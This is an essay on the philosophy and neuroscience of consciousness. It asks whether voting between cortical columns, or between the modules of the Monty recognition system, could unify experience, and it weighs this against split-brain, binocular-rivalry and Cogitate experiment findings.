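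Some features may also be impossible to experience alone. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that nobody can be conscious of a shape without some colour or shade filling it, even if that colour or shade is wrong. A diffuse colour without a shape is possible, so the dependence runs only one way.

Location votes are harder to use if the brain has no clock. Monty's modules take turns on a shared schedule, but in the brain a vote between columns could arrive late. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 2 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so a vote delayed by that long could place a finger on the wrong part of a mug's handle. Columns would have to predict the movement or tolerate errors of about that size.

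### Could one module be enough?

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme also thinks consciousness can arise locally, but only if signals flow both ways. When a picture appears, activity first sweeps forward from V1 to higher visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that a visual experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and neurons within an area exchange signals. The person can report the experience if this exchange later extends to frontal and parietal areas, but the experience does not depend on that. Lamme has in mind cases like Sperling's subjects, who seemed to see more letters than they could name.

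Voting would count as a loop of this sort, since each column affects others that affect it in turn. But there are also loops within a column. In the 2017 network of simulated neurons, the cells for "mug" within one column support one another, and in Monty each module's scores depend on its previous scores. If any loop were enough, a single module could be conscious without exchanging votes, and so could a thermostat, since it turns on a heater that changes the temperature it measures.

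As Kozuch states it in *A new low*, Lamme's theory is that loops within the visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness if certain background conditions hold. What the theory implies about a single column depends on those conditions. If they include being part of an awake brain, then a loop in one column might make a person who is already a subject conscious of a mug. It would not follow that the column is itself a subject, and it would be unclear what the theory implies about a module in Monty, which is not part of anything awake.

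Kozuch notes that the theory has lost support to rivals that require higher-level processing, though those rivals now face problems too. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) challenges both parts of Lamme's claim. People may get the gist of a scene from the forward sweep alone, and experiments have found recurrent activity in the visual cortex for objects that people did not consciously see. Zeki adds that awareness of fast motion in people without a working V1 cannot depend on feedback from V5 to V1. Loops within V5, or between V5 and other areas, might still be necessary. Doerig and colleagues used their unfolding argument against this theory too.

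### Partial unity

All these views allow experiences to be separate. They could also overlap. If only columns that influence each other directly were unified, a person might experience A with B, and B with C, but not A with C. Philosophers call this partial unity, and it means that phenomenal unity is not transitive. Michael Lockwood took the idea seriously in *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989), and Susan Hurley explored it in the 1990s.

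Hurley considered three split-brain patients who could make higher-or-lower judgements about items in opposite halves of the visual field but could not tell whether the items were the same. She suggested that their consciousness might be partly unified. Marcel (1994) replied that the data might have little to do with consciousness, let alone its unity.

Three modules in a row show what partial unity could look like in a voting system. Module A detects the white of a mug, B its warmth, and C the clink of a spoon against it. A and C each exchange votes with B but not with each other. The starting scores are invented, the locations match, each vote has a weight of 1, and each module adds up the votes it receives.

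| Module | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sight) | Mug 5, bowl 5, can 1 | Mug 6, bowl 6, can 0 | Mug 7, bowl 6.3, can −1 |
| B (touch) | Mug 5, bowl 5, can 1 | Mug 7, bowl 5, can 1 | Mug 9, bowl 5, can 0 |
| C (hearing) | Mug 5, bowl 1, can 5 | Mug 6, bowl 2, can 4 | Mug 7, bowl 2.3, can 3 |

After two rounds, all three modules favour the mug. Only C had evidence against the bowl, and this evidence reached A through B. If two contents are experienced together only when their modules exchange votes directly, then the white is experienced with the warmth, and the warmth with the clink, but no experience contains both the white and the clink. Unity is therefore only partial, even though the modules agree completely. This assumes that exchanging votes is enough to unify the modules' contents, which is doubtful when the votes contain neither colour nor warmth.

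Bayne objects that nobody can imagine a partially unified consciousness from within. It is easy to imagine seeing white while feeling warmth, or feeling warmth while hearing a clink. But anyone who tries to imagine all three at once ends up imagining the white and the clink together.

Even opponents of partial unity admit that the objection would be weak if it meant only that people lack the imagination to picture it. In *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (2014), Elizabeth Schechter considers a stronger version, that nothing would even count as imagining it successfully. She replies, as *The Unity of Consciousness* explains, that the same is true of a person with two entirely separate streams of consciousness. Nobody can imagine having both streams from one point of view, because no single point of view includes both. It would be strange to rule out two streams on those grounds before looking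 at any evidence.

Defenders of partial unity can also reply that a partially unified subject would have no perspective that takes in all of their experiences. Defenders should therefore expect attempts to imagine such a perspective to fail.

Schechter defends the idea as coherent but rejects it as an account of split-brain patients. She thinks each patient has two subjects of experience, and that an experience belongs to only one subject, so what looks like one shared experience must be two similar ones. For the three modules, this would mean that B supports two experiences of warmth, one experienced together with the white and the other with the clink. That is hard to accept because B is a single module with a single set of scores. Alternatively, two subjects might share a physical part and, with it, an experience.

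### Counting subjects

The same row of modules could contain one subject, two or three. The answer depends on the rule for counting:

| What counts as a subject | 3 modules in a row | 8 modules | 150,000 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything linked by votes, directly or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each largest group whose members all exchange votes | 2 | 7 | 149,999 |
| Each module with a loop of its own | 3 | 8 | 150,000 |

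Real columns do not form a row, so the middle number would be harder to work out. The way the modules vote does not favour one rule over another. Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate rules out overlaps, but someone who no longer requires unity has no obvious reason to accept that postulate.

Dennett could accept an account that leaves the number of streams of consciousness indefinite. If no draft is the true stream, there may be no exact number of streams, just as there may be no exact number of clouds in the sky. Bayne would regard this indefiniteness as a serious fault, because he argues in *The Quilt of Consciousness* that any adequate account of consciousness must be consistent with its unity.

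The problem also arises outside artificial systems. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes Thomas Nagel's 1971 remark that the idea of a single subject of experience and action is "in difficulties". But the lack of an exact number is harder to accept for subjects than for clouds. If module B detected a burn instead of a pleasant warmth, it would seem to matter whether one subject was in pain or two, yet there might be no answer.

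## What human brains show about agreement and unity

If voting unifies perception, cutting the connections that carry the votes should divide it. Surgeons have come close to doing this in people with severe epilepsy. To stop seizures from spreading, they cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. The columns in each hemisphere keep their links to one another but lose most of their direct links to the other hemisphere.

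### The split brain

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry began with cats and monkeys, as *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* recounts. He cut the corpus callosum and the point where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. An animal then learned a task with one eye covered. When Sperry covered the other eye instead, the animal typically had to relearn the task from the beginning.

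In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga turned to human patients. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and is mostly connected to the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. A patient can therefore name a comb in the right hand but not one in the left. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), Michael Miller, who studied under Gazzaniga, says that a patient who cannot name the comb will still run it through their hair if asked to use it.

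*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient said "dog", drew a fire with the left hand and never reported a hot dog. Each hemisphere had identified its own word correctly, but the patient needed to combine the two. More agreement would not have helped, because voting chooses between rival answers to one question and does not combine different pieces of information.

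Another experiment shows the two hemispheres reaching agreement. According to de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere and had the patient guess it aloud. After each wrong guess, the patient's left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower". A guesser who halves the range each time needs at most four guesses to find one digit among ten. By the end, both hemispheres presumably represented the same digit, but so would two people playing the same game. (De Haan and colleagues mention another interpretation, that one person knew the digit all along and the game only helped them to say it.)

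### Divided perception and undivided control

Outside the laboratory, these patients behave much as other people do and report feeling unchanged by the operation. Some experiments also found less division than the classic account implies. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that patients with a completely severed callosum could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, equally well with either hand or in words.

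Pinto and colleagues also found that one patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. This pattern held whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. If two separate agents each controlled one hand, the results should have depended on which hand was used. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not.

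Other abilities also survive the operation. Most patients can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides of the midline would meet if extended, and they see a dot move when it flashes first on one side and then the other. But they cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same. So information about place and movement seems to cross more easily than information about what an object is. The votes in the 2017 column model carry only an object's identity, so they are poor candidates for whatever still links the hemispheres.

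De Haan and colleagues list three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Subcortical links.** The surgeon leaves many connections below the cortex intact. One structure there, the superior colliculus, combines visual signals from both hemispheres and sends signals back to both.
- **Control of both arms.** Each hemisphere has some influence over the upper arm on its own side, though probably not over the fingers. Nobody has established whether one hemisphere can direct that arm by itself.
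- **Cross-cueing.** One hemisphere makes a small movement of the eyes or face, and the other detects it and works out what it means. An observer might not notice the movement.

Cross-cueing needs very little information when there are few possible answers. Three movements, each present or absent, give eight combinations, enough to pick out any one of five objects. Such a cue resembles a vote because it selects among things the receiver already knows and conveys almost nothing else about what the sender perceives. If cross-cueing explains Pinto's results, the hemispheres agree by exchanging something like votes, and there may still be two conscious subjects.

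If Pinto is right that there is only one subject, the results still count against voting, but for a different reason. De Haan and colleagues compare a split-brain patient's experience, on this view, to a film whose sound and pictures are out of sync. Columns in different hemispheres would then belong to one subject even though they could not agree about shapes, so a single subject would not require voting about shapes. It would remain unclear whether the subject experienced the contents of both hemispheres together.

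Undivided control is weak evidence for a single subject. If developers switched off all voting between two halves of Monty's modules, each half might recognise a different object, but the motor system would still carry out one goal at a time, chosen from both halves' goals. This undivided control would give no reason to think that Monty had one stream of experience, or any at all.

Lukas Volz, who had proposed that cross-cueing explained Pinto's results, co-wrote the 2020 review with Pinto and others. They agreed that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

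### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Volz, Gazzaniga, Miller and colleagues have since tested four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in three of them (NR, TJ and LJ). In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped early because of a problem with an artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. The table gives the number of correct answers when information had to pass between the hemispheres.

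| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Showing on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

When one hemisphere could do the whole task, every patient got at least three-quarters of the answers right. TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, but in the touch test she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it.

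Some of these tests had too few trials to support much. Someone with a 20% chance of guessing each object would name at least three of five correctly about 6% of the time. Bekir and colleagues count NR's score on that test as a failure, but one more correct answer would have made it a success. TJ's 30 attempts at the touch test are much better evidence.

Bekir and colleagues think their results favour cross-cueing as the explanation of Pinto's findings. But in their visual tests, patients counted or compared fingers, whereas Pinto's patients also reported where something had appeared. The three patients with complete cuts also had only 6 to 34 months to recover. Many patients in older studies had lived with a split brain for years, long enough to learn to cue themselves or make better use of their subcortical links.

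Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, used brain scans to look for coordination between the hemispheres. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the team scanned six patients at rest, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. The complete cuts had greatly reduced the coordination, but both patients with partial cuts looked almost normal. This result is surprising only for BT, who had about a tenth of his callosum left, because the other patient still had about 62%.

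The surviving fibres are at the back of BT's callosum, a region that anatomists associate mainly with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to fail the tests of touch. Miller suggests that BT's brain rerouted signals from the front to the back so that they could cross there. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had selective difficulties when researchers tested them within six months of surgery, which supports Miller's suggestion, but nobody tested BT until almost six years after his surgery.

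### How much lateral traffic unity needs

If the callosum's fibres are evenly spread, BT's remaining tenth contains 20 to 25 million of them. Hawkins's estimate of 150,000 columns gives 75,000 in each hemisphere, so BT has roughly 270 to 330 fibres per column. That would be plenty for votes, which need few connections. However, the fibres do not go to every column, so most columns would have to reach the other hemisphere through intermediaries, as columns did in one of Numenta's simulations.

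Normal performance on these tests may require any amount of callosal fibre between none and BT's remnant. Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold, since another patient, JKN, had some difficulties and may have had a slightly smaller remnant. But JKN was probably tested within a year of surgery, so time since surgery could also explain the difference.

Even in BT, normal performance does not show what crosses between the hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may cross instead of sensory detail. BT could name a spoon in his left hand even if only the equivalent of a vote for "spoon" reached his left hemisphere. A better test would be to put a rough spoon in one hand and a smooth one in the other, and ask him which was rougher. If only object identities crossed, he would know that both were spoons but would have to guess which was rougher.

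Workspace theory and integrated information theory both predict that completely cutting the connections between the hemispheres will divide consciousness, because each requires extensive communication between the parts of a conscious system. In Tononi's simplified model in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), this cut turned one complex into two. A third, much weaker complex included both hemispheres and a subcortical element that sent signals to both. The exclusion postulate in later versions of the theory would rule out this third complex because it overlaps the other two.

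According to the theory, if a surgeon kept cutting fibres, consciousness would divide suddenly when one hemisphere became more integrated than the whole brain. BT might be on either side of that point. If he were past it, his hemispheres could exchange enough information to pass every test while each had its own experience. His results are therefore evidence of access unity, and they support phenomenal unity only if the two usually go together.

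### Rivalry between the eyes

Binocular rivalry creates a conflict between the columns in a healthy brain. A viewer looks through a device that shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. The viewer mostly sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a constant blend of the two. The pictures stay the same, so the changes must come from the brain.

Binocular rivalry looks like a contested vote, because the two eyes supply strong evidence for incompatible objects and one object wins for a while. But neither of the voting systems described earlier would keep alternating between the two. In the 2017 network, the winning cells support one another and keep their rivals silent. In Monty, a module's leading hypothesis stays ahead until new evidence overturns it.

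Most models of rivalry add fatigue. In a simple version, the winner tires by an amount *r* at each step and the loser recovers by the same amount. The loser takes over once the winner is more tired by a margin *m*. Just after a switch, the new winner is the fresher of the two by *m*. The difference in fatigue then has to change by 2m, and it changes by 2r at each step, so each percept lasts

2m / 2r = m / r

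steps. With a margin of 6 and a rate of 1, the percept would change every six steps. In people the durations vary unpredictably, which modellers usually reproduce by adding noise. Columns could alternate in this way, but the change would come from tiredness, with no new evidence about what is there.

An experiment by Ilona Kovács and colleagues (1996) fits voting better. They cut up a picture of a monkey's face and a picture of text, and showed each eye a patchwork of both. Viewers often saw the whole face or the whole text, although each required patches from both eyes. Neighbouring columns that supported one another would produce this result, but so could feedback from a higher region that recognised the face.

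### Mixed percepts

During rivalry, people often see a patchwork of both pictures rather than one whole picture, especially when the pictures are large. They may see an eye from the face beside a window from the house, and the boundary between the two pictures moves. Experiments that let people report only "face" or "house" miss much of this. Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) object in *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry* that the usual methods reduce experience to a few fixed categories.

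A patchwork is hard to reconcile with the view that perception is the columns' consensus, because the columns have not reached one. Columns for one part of the visual field favour the face and columns for another favour the house, yet the viewer seems to see both parts at once in a single visual field. Hawkins could say that each patch has a local consensus, but then something other than agreement would have to join the patches.

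Some people also report seeing both interpretations of an ambiguous picture at the same time. *Seeing Double* presents first evidence, from behavioural and brain measurements, that this is a distinct state. The results suggest that the brain can sometimes keep two interpretations available without choosing between them. Both eyes see the same picture in this case, so the results may not apply to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different one.

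### Where activity follows the percept

In the 1990s Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report what they saw during rivalry. About a fifth of the cells recorded in V1 and V2 changed their activity with the percept, compared with about nine-tenths of those in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level region for recognising objects. One would expect this pattern if the brain settled the identity of objects mainly in higher regions. But it doesn't rule out voting in V1, since under the Thousand Brains Theory only some of a column's cells would represent the object.

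But a later paper, *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, reports signals about both pictures in face cells, which respond strongly to faces. If the suppressed picture still reaches these cells, representing an object in a high-level region isn't enough for conscious perception of it. The result also fits Monty's voting better than the 2017 network's, because Monty keeps the losing hypotheses.

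*Introspection, attention or awareness?* (Zaretskaya and Narinyan, 2014) reports that parietal and frontal activity rises during rivalry whatever the pictures show. This seemed to support workspace theory, but people in these experiments usually pressed a button to report what they saw, so the activity might have come from preparing the report.

*The No-Report Paradigm* describes how Stefan Frässle and colleagues studied rivalry without having people press a button to report what they saw. They showed each eye a pattern of stripes, one moving left and the other right. When someone watches moving stripes, their eyes slowly follow the motion and then jump back. During rivalry, the eyes follow whichever motion the person sees, so the researchers could tell what people saw from their eye movements alone. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity associated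 with rivalry almost disappeared when people watched without reporting.

This result weakens the case for frontal involvement less than it may seem to. Frässle and colleagues subtracted the activity that occurred when the picture on the screen really changed. This isolates what is special about changes the brain makes by itself, but it also removes any frontal activity that accompanies every change of percept. Vishal Kapoor and colleagues (2022) used the same eye movements to track monkeys' perception, and found that activity in the prefrontal cortex still reflected which motion the animal saw. Rivalry without reports therefore does not show that local agreement in the visual cortex is enough for consciousness.

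### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested workspace theory and integrated information theory against each other. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene and Tononi, agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as a failure. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

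The study divided 256 participants among three recording methods. Functional MRI, used with 120 people, locates activity well but tracks it slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, follows fast changes from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forward and appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a few targets, so most pictures needed no response.

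| What the researchers tested | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | The back of the cortex represented category and orientation, as predicted | The prefrontal cortex represented category, but there was little or no sign of orientation or identity |
| How the brain maintains it | Category lasted as long as the picture, as predicted, but orientation faded after half a second | Activity rose when the picture appeared, but did not rise again as predicted when it vanished |
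| Which areas work together | The predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex was missing | The main measure found no synchrony of the predicted kind, but another found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

The workspace prediction that failed most clearly was about what happens when a picture disappears. The viewer becomes conscious of a blank screen, so the workspace should update with a second ignition. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. The electrodes were evidently sensitive enough, since 123 of them responded when pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas responded at both times.

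Integrated information theory failed most directly on synchrony. Its supporters had predicted that areas selective for faces or objects would stay synchronised with V1 and V2 for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, and the brain's initial response to the picture explained most of it. Even the theory's successful prediction about duration rested on only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, which stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

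Supporters of integrated information theory can reply that only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, too few for a thorough search. Workspace theorists can argue that people paid little attention to the moment when an irrelevant picture vanished, or that a workspace need not lie mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise their claims about anatomy and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theories. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

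The results also bear on what columns might vote about. Information about category stayed steady at the back of the cortex while the picture remained, as it would if columns had reached a lasting consensus about identity. If columns also kept voting on pose, as Monty's do, information about orientation should have lasted too, but it faded. This fits the 2017 model, whose columns vote only on identity, slightly better than it fits Monty. However, people could presumably still see which way the face was turned as that information faded, and neither kind of vote clearly explains how.

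More experiments are under way. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the experiment with pictures as one of two that the Cogitate team designed. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out tests of the same theories in mice and non-human primates. In animals, researchers can record from many single neurons, which Ferrante and colleagues could not do.

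### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments measured voting between columns. An electrode contact inside the skull is typically 2 to 3 mm across, covering the area of roughly 10 to 100 columns, and its signal cannot show whether they agree. Cutting the callosum removes any votes that pass through it, but also every other signal its fibres carry, so the resulting division could be due to the loss of those other signals.

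The human brain also has links that a voting system might lack. Both hemispheres of a split-brain patient still connect to one brainstem, which helps to control waking and arousal, and each can sense the movements of the body they share. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's programme (2025) describes simulations in which subcortical links alone could not support widespread coordination between the hemispheres. But another of the society's abstracts reports that some networks for sensation and movement seemed to stay coordinated after a complete cut. Bekir's patients with complete cuts also had intact subcortical links, but they failed most of the tests that required the hemispheres to share information.

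Those links might still give the whole person a common level of wakefulness or a shared mood. Monty has nothing like them. Its modules share a motor system and a coordinate system, but no state that resembles being awake.

An experiment on animals could test voting more directly. Researchers could let one whisker or fingertip touch an ambiguous part of a familiar object while another touched a distinctive part, record from the column serving each, and then block the lateral connections between the two columns. If the column with the ambiguous input settled on the right object only while the connections worked, and feedback from higher regions could not explain the difference, that would be good evidence of voting. The researchers would still need another way to find out whether the animal's experience had become less unified.
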